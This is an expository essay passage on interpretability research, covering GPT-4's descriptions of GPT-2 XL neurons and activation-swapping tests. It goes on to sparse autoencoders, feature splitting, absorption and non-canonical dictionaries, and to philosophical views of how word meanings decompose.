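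Some descriptions are too vague for any score to show whether they are correct. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues quote one that reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves open whether the neuron should be active for question marks. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover toppings, Italian food or both. A reader can use a description as a dictionary entry only if it is clear what the description covers, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better than English.

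### Swapping the activations

OpenAI acknowledged that its descriptions covered only what activates a neuron, not the effects of its activity. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might cause later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the model uses neurons as their descriptions suggest. They did this by copying activations from one input to another. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. The researchers also run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the activations of the neurons that supposedly represent years, and put those values into the first run. If the model uses those neurons to represent the year, it should now answer 2001.

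They chose common concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that appear in the descriptions of about 80,000 neurons, 27% of the model, and tested each concept on tasks such as converting units, changing verb tense and naming capitals. For each task they ranked the neurons at random, by GPT-4's scores for the relevant descriptions, and, without using the descriptions, by how much more active each neuron was on words for the concept than on other words in the test inputs. Under each ranking they transplanted the activations of the top few percent of neurons, then of progressively more.

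Neurons chosen by the third ranking changed the answers far more often than randomly chosen neurons did. Neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as random ones, except for numbers, where they did better but still much worse than those from the third ranking. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the behaviour.

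The single-neuron result isn't very surprising. About 13% of the descriptions, covering some 40,000 neurons, concern numbers, so the model may still be able to use many others when the researchers change one. The comparison of rankings is harder to dismiss, because it shows that the first layers do contain neurons that represent these concepts and that GPT-4's descriptions didn't help find most of them.

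Part of the reason may be that one description can fit neurons with different functions. Huang and colleagues suggest that a neuron in the first layer might detect a number, while one in a middle layer might compare two numbers, and GPT-4 could reasonably describe both as responding to "numerical values". In later layers, the researchers found effects only when they changed several consecutive layers together.

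### The same neurons in 2026

Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL for his 2026 essay. Hindustan Times reports that he used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons and now estimates that about 70% of them have one main meaning.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | All 307,200 | 500 at random |
| Who described them | GPT-4 | Cammarata, working with newer AI tools |
| What counted as success | The description predicts over half the variance in activation | The neuron has one main meaning |
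| Share | 1.7% | About 70% |

At the 2023 rate, descriptions of eight or nine neurons in a sample of 500 would have succeeded, compared with about 350 at the 2026 rate. Sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so it explains almost none of the difference.

The blogger thezvi warns against comparing the 1.7% with the 90% that Cammarata estimates for neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, because the two aren't "apples-to-apples". The 1.7% and 70% figures both describe GPT-2 XL, whose weights haven't changed since 2023, so the difference between them comes entirely from how people examined the neurons and what they accepted as a meaning.

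### Better descriptions

Some of the increase is surely real progress in describing neurons. OpenAI found that more capable models write better descriptions, so descriptions should improve as models do. Methods have also improved, with later systems generating many candidate descriptions for each neuron and keeping the best one. In January 2026, *NeuronScope* still called polysemanticity widespread in language models, but argued that methods which describe a neuron in a single pass struggle to capture it.

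Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated functions because the analysis tool used only the text before each activation. Many of the unexplained activations came just before the word "boat", so the neuron was often predicting the next word.

In another case, which thezvi quotes, a neuron in a frontier language model was active mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The addresses contained words with "pr" once decoded, and the Bengali also fit the pattern once translated. A describer who could read neither Bengali nor Base64 would have reported three unrelated triggers. The example would be even stronger if the neuron stayed inactive on Bengali text and encoded addresses without such words.

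### A looser standard

The standard for success also changed. In 2023 a description had to predict how strongly the neuron activated on each token. The 2026 question is whether the neuron has one *main* meaning, even if it has others. Cammarata says the share of neurons with one job depends on how many of the weaker activations an observer considers and on what the observer counts as one thing. The Titanic neuron, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines.

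Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in a sample of a thousand words a neuron has an activation of 10 on ten words about the Titanic and 5 on sixty words about other ships and engines. A perfect prediction from the description "the Titanic" would put 10 on the first ten words and zero everywhere else. Its correlation with the actual activations is 0.63, so the description captures about 40% of the variance and the neuron fails the 2023 test. An observer who reads only the strongest activations would find one main meaning and pass the neuron. Both verdicts are reasonable, because the 2023 test measures how well the description predicts all the activations, while the observer judges whether the strongest ones share a meaning.

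The newer standard is looser in some ways but can be stricter about lists. A description such as "cars or cats" could pass the 2023 test, while an observer in 2026 might count two meanings. But Cammarata would often be lenient here too.

Researchers could separate the effect of better descriptions from the effect of the new standard by applying the old standard to the new descriptions of the same 500 neurons. The same model would have to make the predictions for the 2023 and 2026 descriptions, because a better simulator could raise the scores by itself. If 150 of the new descriptions passed, better descriptions would account for the rise from 1.7% to 30%, and the new standard for the rise from 30% to 70%. Huang and colleagues' test for false positives would add inputs chosen because they fit the description, not because of the neuron's activity, which both standards lack. Their transplants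 would then show whether researchers can also use the better descriptions to find the neurons that matter to the output.

Neel Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that people may understand some of what a neuron does but not all of it. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. This worry applies to both figures, because a researcher who scores or judges neurons one at a time doesn't learn what they mean in combination.

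## Learned dictionaries of features in place of neurons

Most of GPT-2 XL's neurons got poor descriptions in 2023, possibly because neurons are the wrong units to describe. If a layer stores its features in superposition, as overlapping directions, a dictionary should have one entry per direction instead of one per neuron. Nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find them.

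### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Each number in the list is the activation of one dictionary entry. With x for the layer's activations and m for the number of entries, the SAE computes:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

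The encoder equation gives fᵢ, the activation of entry i, from that entry's weights wᵢ and constant bᵢ. The decoder equation multiplies each entry's direction dᵢ by its activation, and adds up the results and a constant vector c. Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to reduce

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_m‖d_m‖)

averaged over a very large number of activations. The bars stand for the length of a vector. The squared term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds x, and the rest, known as an L1 penalty, makes activity costly. The SAE therefore does best when it rebuilds each x from a few entries. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active and makes the rebuilt activations less accurate. The penalty includes the length of each direction because the SAE could otherwise halve every activation, double every direction and pay half as much for the same result.

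The pentagon of five features in two units shows what an SAE can recover. When only feature 2 is on, the two units have activations of 0.31 and 0.95, which are hard to interpret on their own. Suppose an SAE has an entry for each of the five directions. The dot products of the activations with these directions are 1 for entry 2, 0.31 for entries 1 and 3, and negative for the other two. The encoder can subtract 0.31 to remove the false readings, which lowers the true one to 0.69, and then multiply by 1.45 to bring it back to 1. Only entry 2 is then active, and the decoder rebuilds (0.31, 0.95) exactly.

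The SAE can't recover information that the layer has lost. When features 1 and 3 are active together, they produce the same activations as a weak feature 2, so this SAE would activate only entry 2, at 0.45.

### 4,096 entries for 512 neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried the method on an Anthropic transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion sets of activations from that layer, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. They excluded 168 of its entries that were never active in 100 million examples and another 292 that were active on fewer than one example in a million, which left 3,636.

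One of the remaining entries responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry is active. That share rises from 25% when the entry is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Switching the entry off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Nobody would have found the entry by examining neurons one at a time, because its direction gives a weight of at least 0.1 to 27 neurons. The neuron whose activity follows the entry most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

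The Arabic entry was a hand-picked easy case, so the researchers also compared randomly chosen entries and neurons. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 entries and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from all levels of activation, not just the strongest. He gave each range up to 14 points, based partly on how well the active tokens fitted his interpretation and partly on how well the effects on the model's output did.

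The researchers also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, describe entries and neurons, then use the descriptions to predict which tokens each one makes more likely. They trained a second transformer from different random weights, learned a second dictionary for it, and searched that dictionary for the closest match to each entry in the first.

| Measure | Dictionary entries | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
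| Median human score, out of 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude's accuracy on output tokens (50% by guessing) | 74% | 58% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in the second model | 0.72 | 0.46 |

A score of 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about what a neuron represented. He was the only rater and a member of the team, and he may have been able to guess from their appearance which items were neurons and which were dictionary entries. These problems could explain a small gap, but are unlikely to explain one between 0 and 12. It is less clear that the result applies to other models, because a network with only 512 neurons may have to use each one to represent more than a large model does. Arora and colleagues also got much better results from neurons when they used them to trace circuits.

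An SAE might find readable entries in any network that processes English, simply because English has patterns. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another SAE on the result. Many of its entries responded to a single token, but the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest.

The dictionary also misses some of what the layer does. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit to its predictions. With 131,072 entries, or 256 per neuron, the figure rose to 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point should take more entries than the one before.

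Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and also found many readable directions. About 4% of the dictionary's directions could each be explained by a single neuron and another 4% by two to ten neurons, while the other 92% were spread over many neurons.

### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

Seven months later, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on any token, and these active entries together explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

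In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the smallest dictionary's entries were never active, compared with 35% of the middle one's and 65% of the largest one's. The largest dictionary therefore had about 11.7 million active entries and the middle one about 2.7 million, so eight times as many entries gave only about four times as many active ones. Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce the number of inactive entries.

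The best-known entry responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it, although the SAE learned only from text. Grindrod (2026), who considers in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* whether such entries could serve as a basic lexicon for word meanings, reports that when researchers steered Claude with this entry, it talked about nothing but the bridge and even identified itself as the bridge. He adds that steering usually pushes an entry to activation levels that it wouldn't reach on its own.

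The name fits the examples that activate the entry most strongly, but other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions also activate it more weakly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes by an outside reader, objects that the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time the entry is active. A label based on the strongest examples doesn't fit the rest, as was also true of CLIP's Donald Trump neuron and the BERT neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied.

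### Entries that split, merge and absorb

The researchers chose the sizes of all these dictionaries. If a network had a definite vocabulary, a large enough dictionary would list it, and further entries would be unnecessary. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited size would find some ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of that set.

Some of their evidence fits that picture. In their 512-entry dictionary, one entry was active for base64 data. The 4,096-entry dictionary had three such entries, one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text, and the 16,384-entry dictionary had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. The three entries reflect real differences. For instance, a single digit in base64 is almost never followed by another single digit, because the model's tokeniser would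 have joined the two, so the entry for digits predicts other digits less strongly.

Other splits are harder to accept as vocabulary. One dictionary had more than a hundred entries that mainly respond to the word "the", each in a different context. A network could instead combine one feature for "the" with another for physics. Bricken and colleagues suggest that separate entries may be needed because adding those two features would only raise the chances of words that follow "the" and words common in physics, whereas an entry for "the" in physics can favour the words that follow "the" in physics texts. But they acknowledge that the penalty might have made the SAE split features that the network keeps whole.

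The penalty can do this even when the network has a simple vocabulary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine entries, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only "blue square".

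Training favors the nine merged entries because they incur a smaller penalty. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, each with an activation of 1. Two separate entries rebuild the combined vector exactly, with a penalty of (1 + 1)λ = 2λ. A single entry of length 1 pointing halfway between them also rebuilds it exactly, but its activation is √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. However, the list of nine merged entries doesn't show that a blue square and a blue circle have anything in common. This merging is called composition, and it makes a dictionary longer without adding information.

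In absorption, a general entry stays off in some cases it should cover because a more specific entry is active. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for women's names and another for the name "Lily". We would expect both to be active when the text mentions Lily. But if the direction of the "Lily" entry also includes what women's names share, that entry can reconstruct the activations on its own. Leaving the general entry off then lowers the SAE's sparsity penalty, so the general entry comes to stand for women's names except Lily. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a similar case, in which an entry for words that start with L may stay off at "lion" because "lion" has its own entry.

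Absorption counts against separability, because what the general entry stands for depends on which specific entries the dictionary contains. It is also hard to notice, because the strongest examples would all be women's names and few people would ask why Lily was missing. Someone who used the entry to find every woman in a text would miss every mention of Lily.

### Looking for canonical units

Leask and colleagues set three requirements for a definite vocabulary, or canonical set of units. The set must be unique and complete, and its units must be atomic, meaning that they can't be divided into smaller parts. The researchers tested completeness and atomicity.

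To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. If an entry adds information that the smaller dictionary lacks, the rebuilt activations should improve. If the smaller dictionary already has that information, adding the entry counts it twice and makes the reconstruction worse. Trying every combination would take too long, so they also compared directions. They counted an entry from the larger dictionary as novel if its cosine similarity to every entry in the smaller one was below 0.7.

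The researchers found that some entries in larger dictionaries were finer versions of entries in smaller ones, while others were new. The smaller dictionaries were therefore missing some information entirely, as well as summarizing some of it coarsely. A dictionary of 768 entries was unlikely to be complete, but the same pattern held at each step up to 12,288. The researchers could turn each dictionary into the next larger one by adding the new entries and then swapping groups of overlapping ones, and both steps improved the result on average.

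To test whether entries are atomic, they trained SAEs on the directions of another SAE's entries instead of on a network's activations. These meta-SAEs reconstruct each entry approximately from a few more basic ones. One split an entry for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The parts resembled entries in smaller dictionaries, which suggests that larger dictionaries combine entries from smaller ones as well as splitting them.

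The Einstein example is weaker evidence than the stitching results. A direction can be roughly the sum of others without the network treating it as a sum. "Famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck, so something about Einstein must lie outside those three parts. Many English words can be defined using others and still belong in the dictionary, as "bachelor" does even though it means "unmarried man". But the meta-SAE does show that a feature isn't necessarily basic just because an SAE gives it a single entry.

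### Training the same dictionary twice

Uniqueness is easier to test, because researchers can train an SAE again with different starting weights. Paulo and Belrose did this with a dictionary of about 32,000 entries for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained both SAEs on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a pair as shared if both methods produced it and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

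By that standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. The share was 30% for a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries per dictionary. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe both shared and unshared entries, then scored the descriptions. Shared entries scored higher on average, but many unshared ones had good descriptions too. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest entry in the other dictionary responded to something quite different. Each training run therefore misses readable entries that another run finds.

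Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. The results above come from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest activations and set the rest to zero instead of using an L1 penalty. Agreement was higher among SAEs with the older L1 penalty. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which more than 90% of entries were shared. Those dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU, which probably explains much of the difference. It may also help explain why Bricken and colleagues found fairly good matches even between two separately trained transformers.

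Dictionaries that disagree can still reflect something stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each entry was to reappear in another training run. Stable entries carried most of the information that mattered for rebuilding the activations and for the model's predictions. Unstable entries had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare details of spelling or form. In an artificial example with known true features, separate runs found the same small region of the activation space but divided it into entries differently.

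Colour is a rough analogy for how that can happen. Hues form a continuous circle, and one language may have separate words for green and blue while another has one word for both. Speakers of both languages see the same colours, and neither vocabulary is wrong. If a network represents something that varies continuously, an SAE has to divide it somewhere, and its random starting weights may determine where. The region as a whole would then pass the test of sharing, but the individual entries would fail it. Paulo and Belrose's Supreme Court entry, however, looks more like a word that one dictionary has and the other lacks. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that two dictionaries can perform alike without containing the same entries.

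### Dictionaries that are useful without being canonical

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activations, not a universal list of its features. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several SAE sizes and keep the one that suits their task. English dictionaries also vary in size to suit their readers.

This is a good reply for researchers who want to steer a model towards a topic or learn what it detects in a text, since they need an entry that works and can check that it does. It is a poor reply for anyone hoping to list all of a model's features and confirm that none is dangerous, a hope that Paulo and Belrose trace to earlier work on superposition. The absence of a dangerous feature from the list proves little if another training run would have produced a different list. Gaps left by absorption also matter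 more here, because an entry could miss the text that somebody is looking for.

Another reply is to change the training. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, contain several dictionaries of increasing size, each including all the entries of the smaller ones. Each dictionary has to rebuild the activations using only its own entries. In an ordinary SAE, the general entry for women's names can stay off when the entry for "Lily" is active. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest dictionary may have no entry for "Lily", so it rebuilds the activations more accurately if the general entry is active for that name too. This training also keeps "blue" and "square" among the early entries, because six basic entries cover more cases than six of the nine combinations.

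Nested dictionaries make holes in the general entries less likely, but the researcher still chooses their sizes. The design also builds in the assumption that features form a hierarchy from general to specific. Bricken and colleagues found that their entries didn't form a simple tree, because entries at one size could both split and merge at the next.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the search for a complete list of features may rest on a mistake about how networks compute. He thinks there is good evidence for the weak claim that networks represent many features as directions. A complete list requires the strong claim that networks represent everything as directions, and it also requires each direction to have a meaning that people can understand on its own. SAEs' success at finding readable features supports only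 the weak claim, because a method that looks for directions will find them whether or not the network also works in other ways.

Smith objects to the idea that each dictionary entry has one meaning. "Dog" seems like a simple concept, but it covers greyhounds and terriers, and nothing determines which level of detail a network should use. Adding entries doesn't resolve this, because a large enough dictionary could have one entry for every piece of text in its training data. He compares such a dictionary to Borges's character Funes, who remembers everything and invents a separate name for every number, and so can't grasp what a number system is for.

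He also points out that some parts of a computation have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter that matters to the program but corresponds to nothing in its input or output. A network might have directions like that, and a researcher would find no common theme in the texts that activate them. Context can matter even for entries that do have a theme. When Smith studied how small models handle relative clauses, some entries seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but their strongest examples across a whole data set suggested something narrower.

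Smith's most radical point, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A chess program may always move its knights correctly without storing the rule for knights, because many small habits together produce legal moves. A dictionary of any size would have no entry for that rule. An entry for Arabic text likewise gives little information about how the network recognises Arabic.

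Smith works on SAEs himself and doesn't think they need the strong claim to be useful. His argument also leaves open how much of a network works in these other ways. Some of the best evidence that readable entries give only a partial account of a network comes from *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026). Liu and Deng read entries from their weights instead of from example texts, checking whether the output tokens each entry makes more likely form a clear group. Averaged over layers, about 24% of entries passed in the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and about 26% in the 9-billion version.

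Those shares depend heavily on the three cut-offs Liu and Deng chose. They set each one at the median of one layer, so at most half of that layer's entries could pass. An entry that fails may still have a topic, such as legal writing, without favouring particular words. But the cut-offs do separate entries that behave differently. In at least 88% of pairs, switching off an entry that had passed changed its top token's score more than it did for a comparable entry that had failed. Liu and Deng suggest that other entries may affect where the next layer directs its attention, which a list of words would not show.

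### Entries that dominate a layer

If dictionaries don't have to be canonical, researchers still need some way to tell a good one from a bad one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose that the entries should form an "atomic interpretable unit basis", a set of basic units in which people can explain what a network does. They derive five criteria:

- Each concept has only one entry.
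- Every concept has an entry.
- Each entry stands for one concept.
- Every entry is active on some input.
- Only a few entries are active on any one input.

"Atomic" is a weaker requirement here than it is for Leask and colleagues. An entry is atomic if the explanation treats it as basic, even if somebody could divide it in another setting. The dictionary also doesn't have to be unique, so two dictionaries with different entries could both meet the requirements.

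The criteria still depend on a layer having some appropriate number of concepts. A dictionary with fewer entries must leave concepts out or put several in one entry, and a dictionary with more must have idle or duplicate entries. Leask and colleagues' results cast doubt on there being one such number, but a researcher can still use the framework by picking a number for a particular purpose.

Zhang and Wang's most useful contribution is a change in how to average the scores of dictionary entries. Evaluations usually give every entry equal weight. Zhang and Wang measure how dominant an entry is by its share of the total activation on an input. If three entries have activations of 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Across the SAEs they studied, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 entries, the ten most frequently active entries typically accounted for 7.8% of the activation, and in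 some SAEs for over 30%.

Zhang and Wang report that the most dominant entries were systematically harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. A dictionary with thousands of clear but rarely used entries can therefore have a high average interpretability score even if its most dominant entries are unclear. Bricken and colleagues' median of 12 out of 14 has the same limitation, because it gives a rare entry as much weight as a common one.

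Pushing for fewer active entries may make this worse. In SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang found that sparser dictionaries had more dominant entries in 17 of the 18 combinations of size and design they compared. The penalty meant to separate features may partly be switching off minor entries and leaving more of the activation to a few large ones.

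## Taking one word apart: the features behind "growing" in Moby-Dick

If people can read the entries of an SAE, they might also be able to treat them as the parts of a word's meaning. Grindrod tries this on one word from the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, where Ishmael goes to sea "whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". He looked up which entries were active on "growing" in the dictionary of 4,096 entries that Bricken and colleagues had learned from a one-layer transformer. Only four had activations above zero when rounded to two decimal places.

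| Entry | What it responds to | Activation, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 347 | Forms of "grow" | 45.44 |
| 3962 | First-person words and the passage of time | 15.02 |
| 3139 | Verbs ending in "-ing" | 12.43 |
| 3663 | Verbs about the body | 8.29 |

The percentages are presumably relative to each entry's highest activation rather than shares of a whole, so 45% against 15% doesn't mean that "grow" contributes three times as much. Grindrod says he cherry-picked the example because it was clean. Most words activate more entries, some of which are hard to connect with the word's meaning.

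Even in this favorable example, the entries are an odd mix. "Grow" and "-ing" are the two halves of the word itself, while the other two entries seem to describe the situation. The entry for body verbs can't be a response to Ishmael's mouth, because this kind of language model reads from left to right and has seen only "Whenever I find myself" before it reaches "growing". The entry may reflect what tends to come next after such words.

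A reader also couldn't tell from the four labels which sense of "growing" is present, and a definition of the word ought to begin with that. When Ishmael describes himself as "growing grim," he means that he is becoming grim, not getting bigger. According to its automatic description, entry 347 is more active when "grow" refers to a literal increase in size, so its strength may hint at the difference.

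### Atoms, parts and neighbours

Philosophers have three main views of where a word's meaning comes from. Under semantic atomism, a word can have its meaning regardless of what other words mean, for instance by referring to something in the world. *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Musil, 2020) gives the example that "dog" refers to dogs independently of "horse" referring to horses. Under decomposition, a word's meaning consists of more basic meanings, as "bachelor" consists of "unmarried" and "man". Under semantic holism, a word gets its meaning from its relations to many or all other words. Musil's example is "mammal", which nobody could use correctly without knowing words such as "animal" and some words for kinds of animals.

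Decomposition is compatible with the other two. The basic meanings might themselves be atoms. Or, as Grindrod notes, every word might be related to every basic meaning, which would arguably be a form of holism.

Language models look holistic at first. In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024), Grindrod, Porter and Hansen illustrate why with invented counts of how often three animal words appear near three others.

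| | "paws" | "bark" | "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row is a vector. The cosine similarity is 0.61 between "dog" and "cat", 0.21 between "dog" and "bird", and 0.06 between "cat" and "bird". The table contains only information about how each word occurs with other words, and nothing in it connects "dog" to an actual dog. Large models start from a much more elaborate version of the same information.

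The standard objection to holism is that it makes meaning unstable. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all the others, learning one new word changes every meaning a person has, and two people with different vocabularies never mean quite the same thing. Grindrod and his co-authors reply that only a word's distances relative to other words matter, not its position in the space. On this view, "dog" can mean the same thing in two models with entirely different axes if it has the same nearest neighbours in both. They trained two small models on growing amounts of text and found that the stability of a word's relative distances was roughly proportional to how frequently and consistently the text used it.

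SAEs suggest a rival account, which Grindrod calls the feature composition view. Perhaps a word's features determine its neighbours, so that "king" is near "queen" because both contain a feature for royalty. This would also explain how models handle context. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the layers could remove features such as "ferocious" and "large" from "lion" and add "cuddly" and "soft".

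### Cutting words into strips

One argument, if sound, would show that the SAE's entries are parts of the meaning of "growing". The SAE rebuilds the activation by adding up these entries, so they must be the activation's parts. If the activation carries the word's meaning, they must also be parts of that meaning.

Grindrod responds by imagining every English word printed on its own sheet of A4, with each sheet cut into ten equal columns. Many strips will be duplicates, so the same strip can help rebuild several words. But the strips have no meaning, and what they have in common depends on the font, the page and where the cuts fall.

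The analogy shows that the argument fails, because rebuilding works equally well for strips. But the analogy doesn't show that entries are as meaningless as strips. People can label many entries, and Grindrod accepts that this counts in favour of decomposition.

A correct label doesn't show that an entry is part of a word's meaning either. Suppose one strip happened to show "ing". It would help rebuild both "growing" and "king", and the label "ing" would be correct, but the strip would be part of the meaning only in "growing", where the ending marks a form of the verb. A better test is to remove an entry and see whether the matching part of the meaning disappears. Without entry 3139, the model should treat "growing" like "grow" and otherwise behave as before. Grindrod's example looks up activations but doesn't include this kind of test.

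### Red without colour

Jerry Fodor defended decomposition with Jerrold Katz in 1963, then spent much of his career arguing against it. Grindrod reviews his objections, including that philosophers have found few convincing definitions beyond those of "bachelor" and "vixen", and that there is little evidence that children learn basic meanings first and combine them later. Definitions also require separating truths that hold because of meaning ("bachelors are unmarried") from those that are merely facts about the world, and Fodor relied on W. V. O. Quine's argument that nobody can do this without going in a circle.

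A decompositionist can reply that features are a new kind of evidence. Researchers extract them from large amounts of real language instead of inventing them, so they may find parts that philosophers missed. Older definitions may also have failed because they treated each part as either present or absent, while a feature can contribute to any degree. In response to Quine, Noam Chomsky has argued that whether some truths hold by meaning is an empirical question, and perhaps features will help to answer it.

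These replies keep the project alive, but they are mostly promises. Entry 347 doesn't define "grow". It just responds to it.

Fodor's residuum problem is harder. If "red" means "colour" plus something else, that something else should have a meaning of its own once "colour" is removed. This works for "bachelor", where removing "unmarried" leaves "man". But anything that separates red from the other colours already picks out a colour, so the remainder alone would define "red", and "colour" is not needed as a part.

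If "colour" is the direction (1, 0) and "red" is the vector (1, 0.8), subtracting "colour" from "red" leaves (0, 0.8). We can always compute a remainder like this, but that doesn't guarantee that any text would produce it, or that it would mean anything if one did.

The decompositionist could reply that a part doesn't have to make sense on its own. Linguists describe the sound "b" partly by where the mouth closes. Nobody can pronounce a "b" that closes nowhere, yet the place of closure is still a good part of the description. I think this is the best reply available, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to read features as words, because it treats features as ingredients, some of which can't be dictionary entries.

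Grindrod leaves the problem open, though he sees something like it in "growing", where the "grow" entry contributes so much that it leaves little for other parts to add.

### Half a feature

Letting features contribute by degree creates a problem. Grindrod imagines "king" as a sum of "masculine", "royal", "leader" and "head of family", and asks what it would mean to halve the activation of "royal", since a person is either royal or not.

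The *Moby-Dick* example suggests that partial activation is normal. If the percentages are relative to each entry's own maximum, the "-ing" entry is only about 12% active on "growing", even though the word clearly ends in "-ing". According to its automatic description, the entry is more active for common verbs, so its activation depends on more than the ending.

There are several ways to make sense of a weak activation, and each has trouble with this case:

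- It could express the network's confidence, so that half of "royal" means "possibly royal". But there is no doubt about how "growing" ends.
- It could mark a looser association, as it did for CLIP's Donald Trump neuron. Half of "royal" might then suit a duke's butler. The entry's meaning would change with its strength, though, and it would fail the test of discreteness.
- It could be interference from other features in superposition. Grindrod suggests that a network might ignore activations below some level, and that a larger network without superposition would have no such noise.

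The last of these is plausible for the body entry, at 8%. But the more activations we dismiss as noise, the fewer parts a word has. With a cut-off at 20%, "growing" would consist only of "grow".

### Entries that look like small encyclopaedia articles

A single hand-picked word is weak evidence, so Grindrod also sampled 25 entries at random from SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, five from each of five layers. The descriptions in the earliest layer include references to salt, roofs and air conditioning systems. Later layers have entries for sports injuries, video compression standards and pilot credentials. Few of these could be components of many other meanings, because they are already the meanings of ordinary words, like salt, or whole subjects, like video compression standards.

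He blames the way researchers make dictionaries. They add entries to describe the model in more detail, and a dictionary with tens of millions of entries has more entries than the language has words. Nothing then pushes the dictionary towards a small set of basic meanings, and splitting and absorption move it further away.

Matryoshka SAEs, which push some entries to be general, make him only slightly more hopeful. In a sample from one of them, the most general group includes an entry for forms of "to be", but also one for error handling in just-in-time compilation, a technique for running computer programs.

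A defender could fairly say that Grindrod expects too much of these dictionaries. A layer's activations carry everything the model needs to predict text, including grammar, subject matter and layout, and an SAE has to account for all of it. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Grindrod cites, has noted that many features concern syntax or word endings instead of anything a philosopher would call a meaning. An SAE's failure to find the parts of word meanings therefore doesn't show that there aren't any, only that nobody can currently read them off a list of SAE entries.

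### What lies between two features

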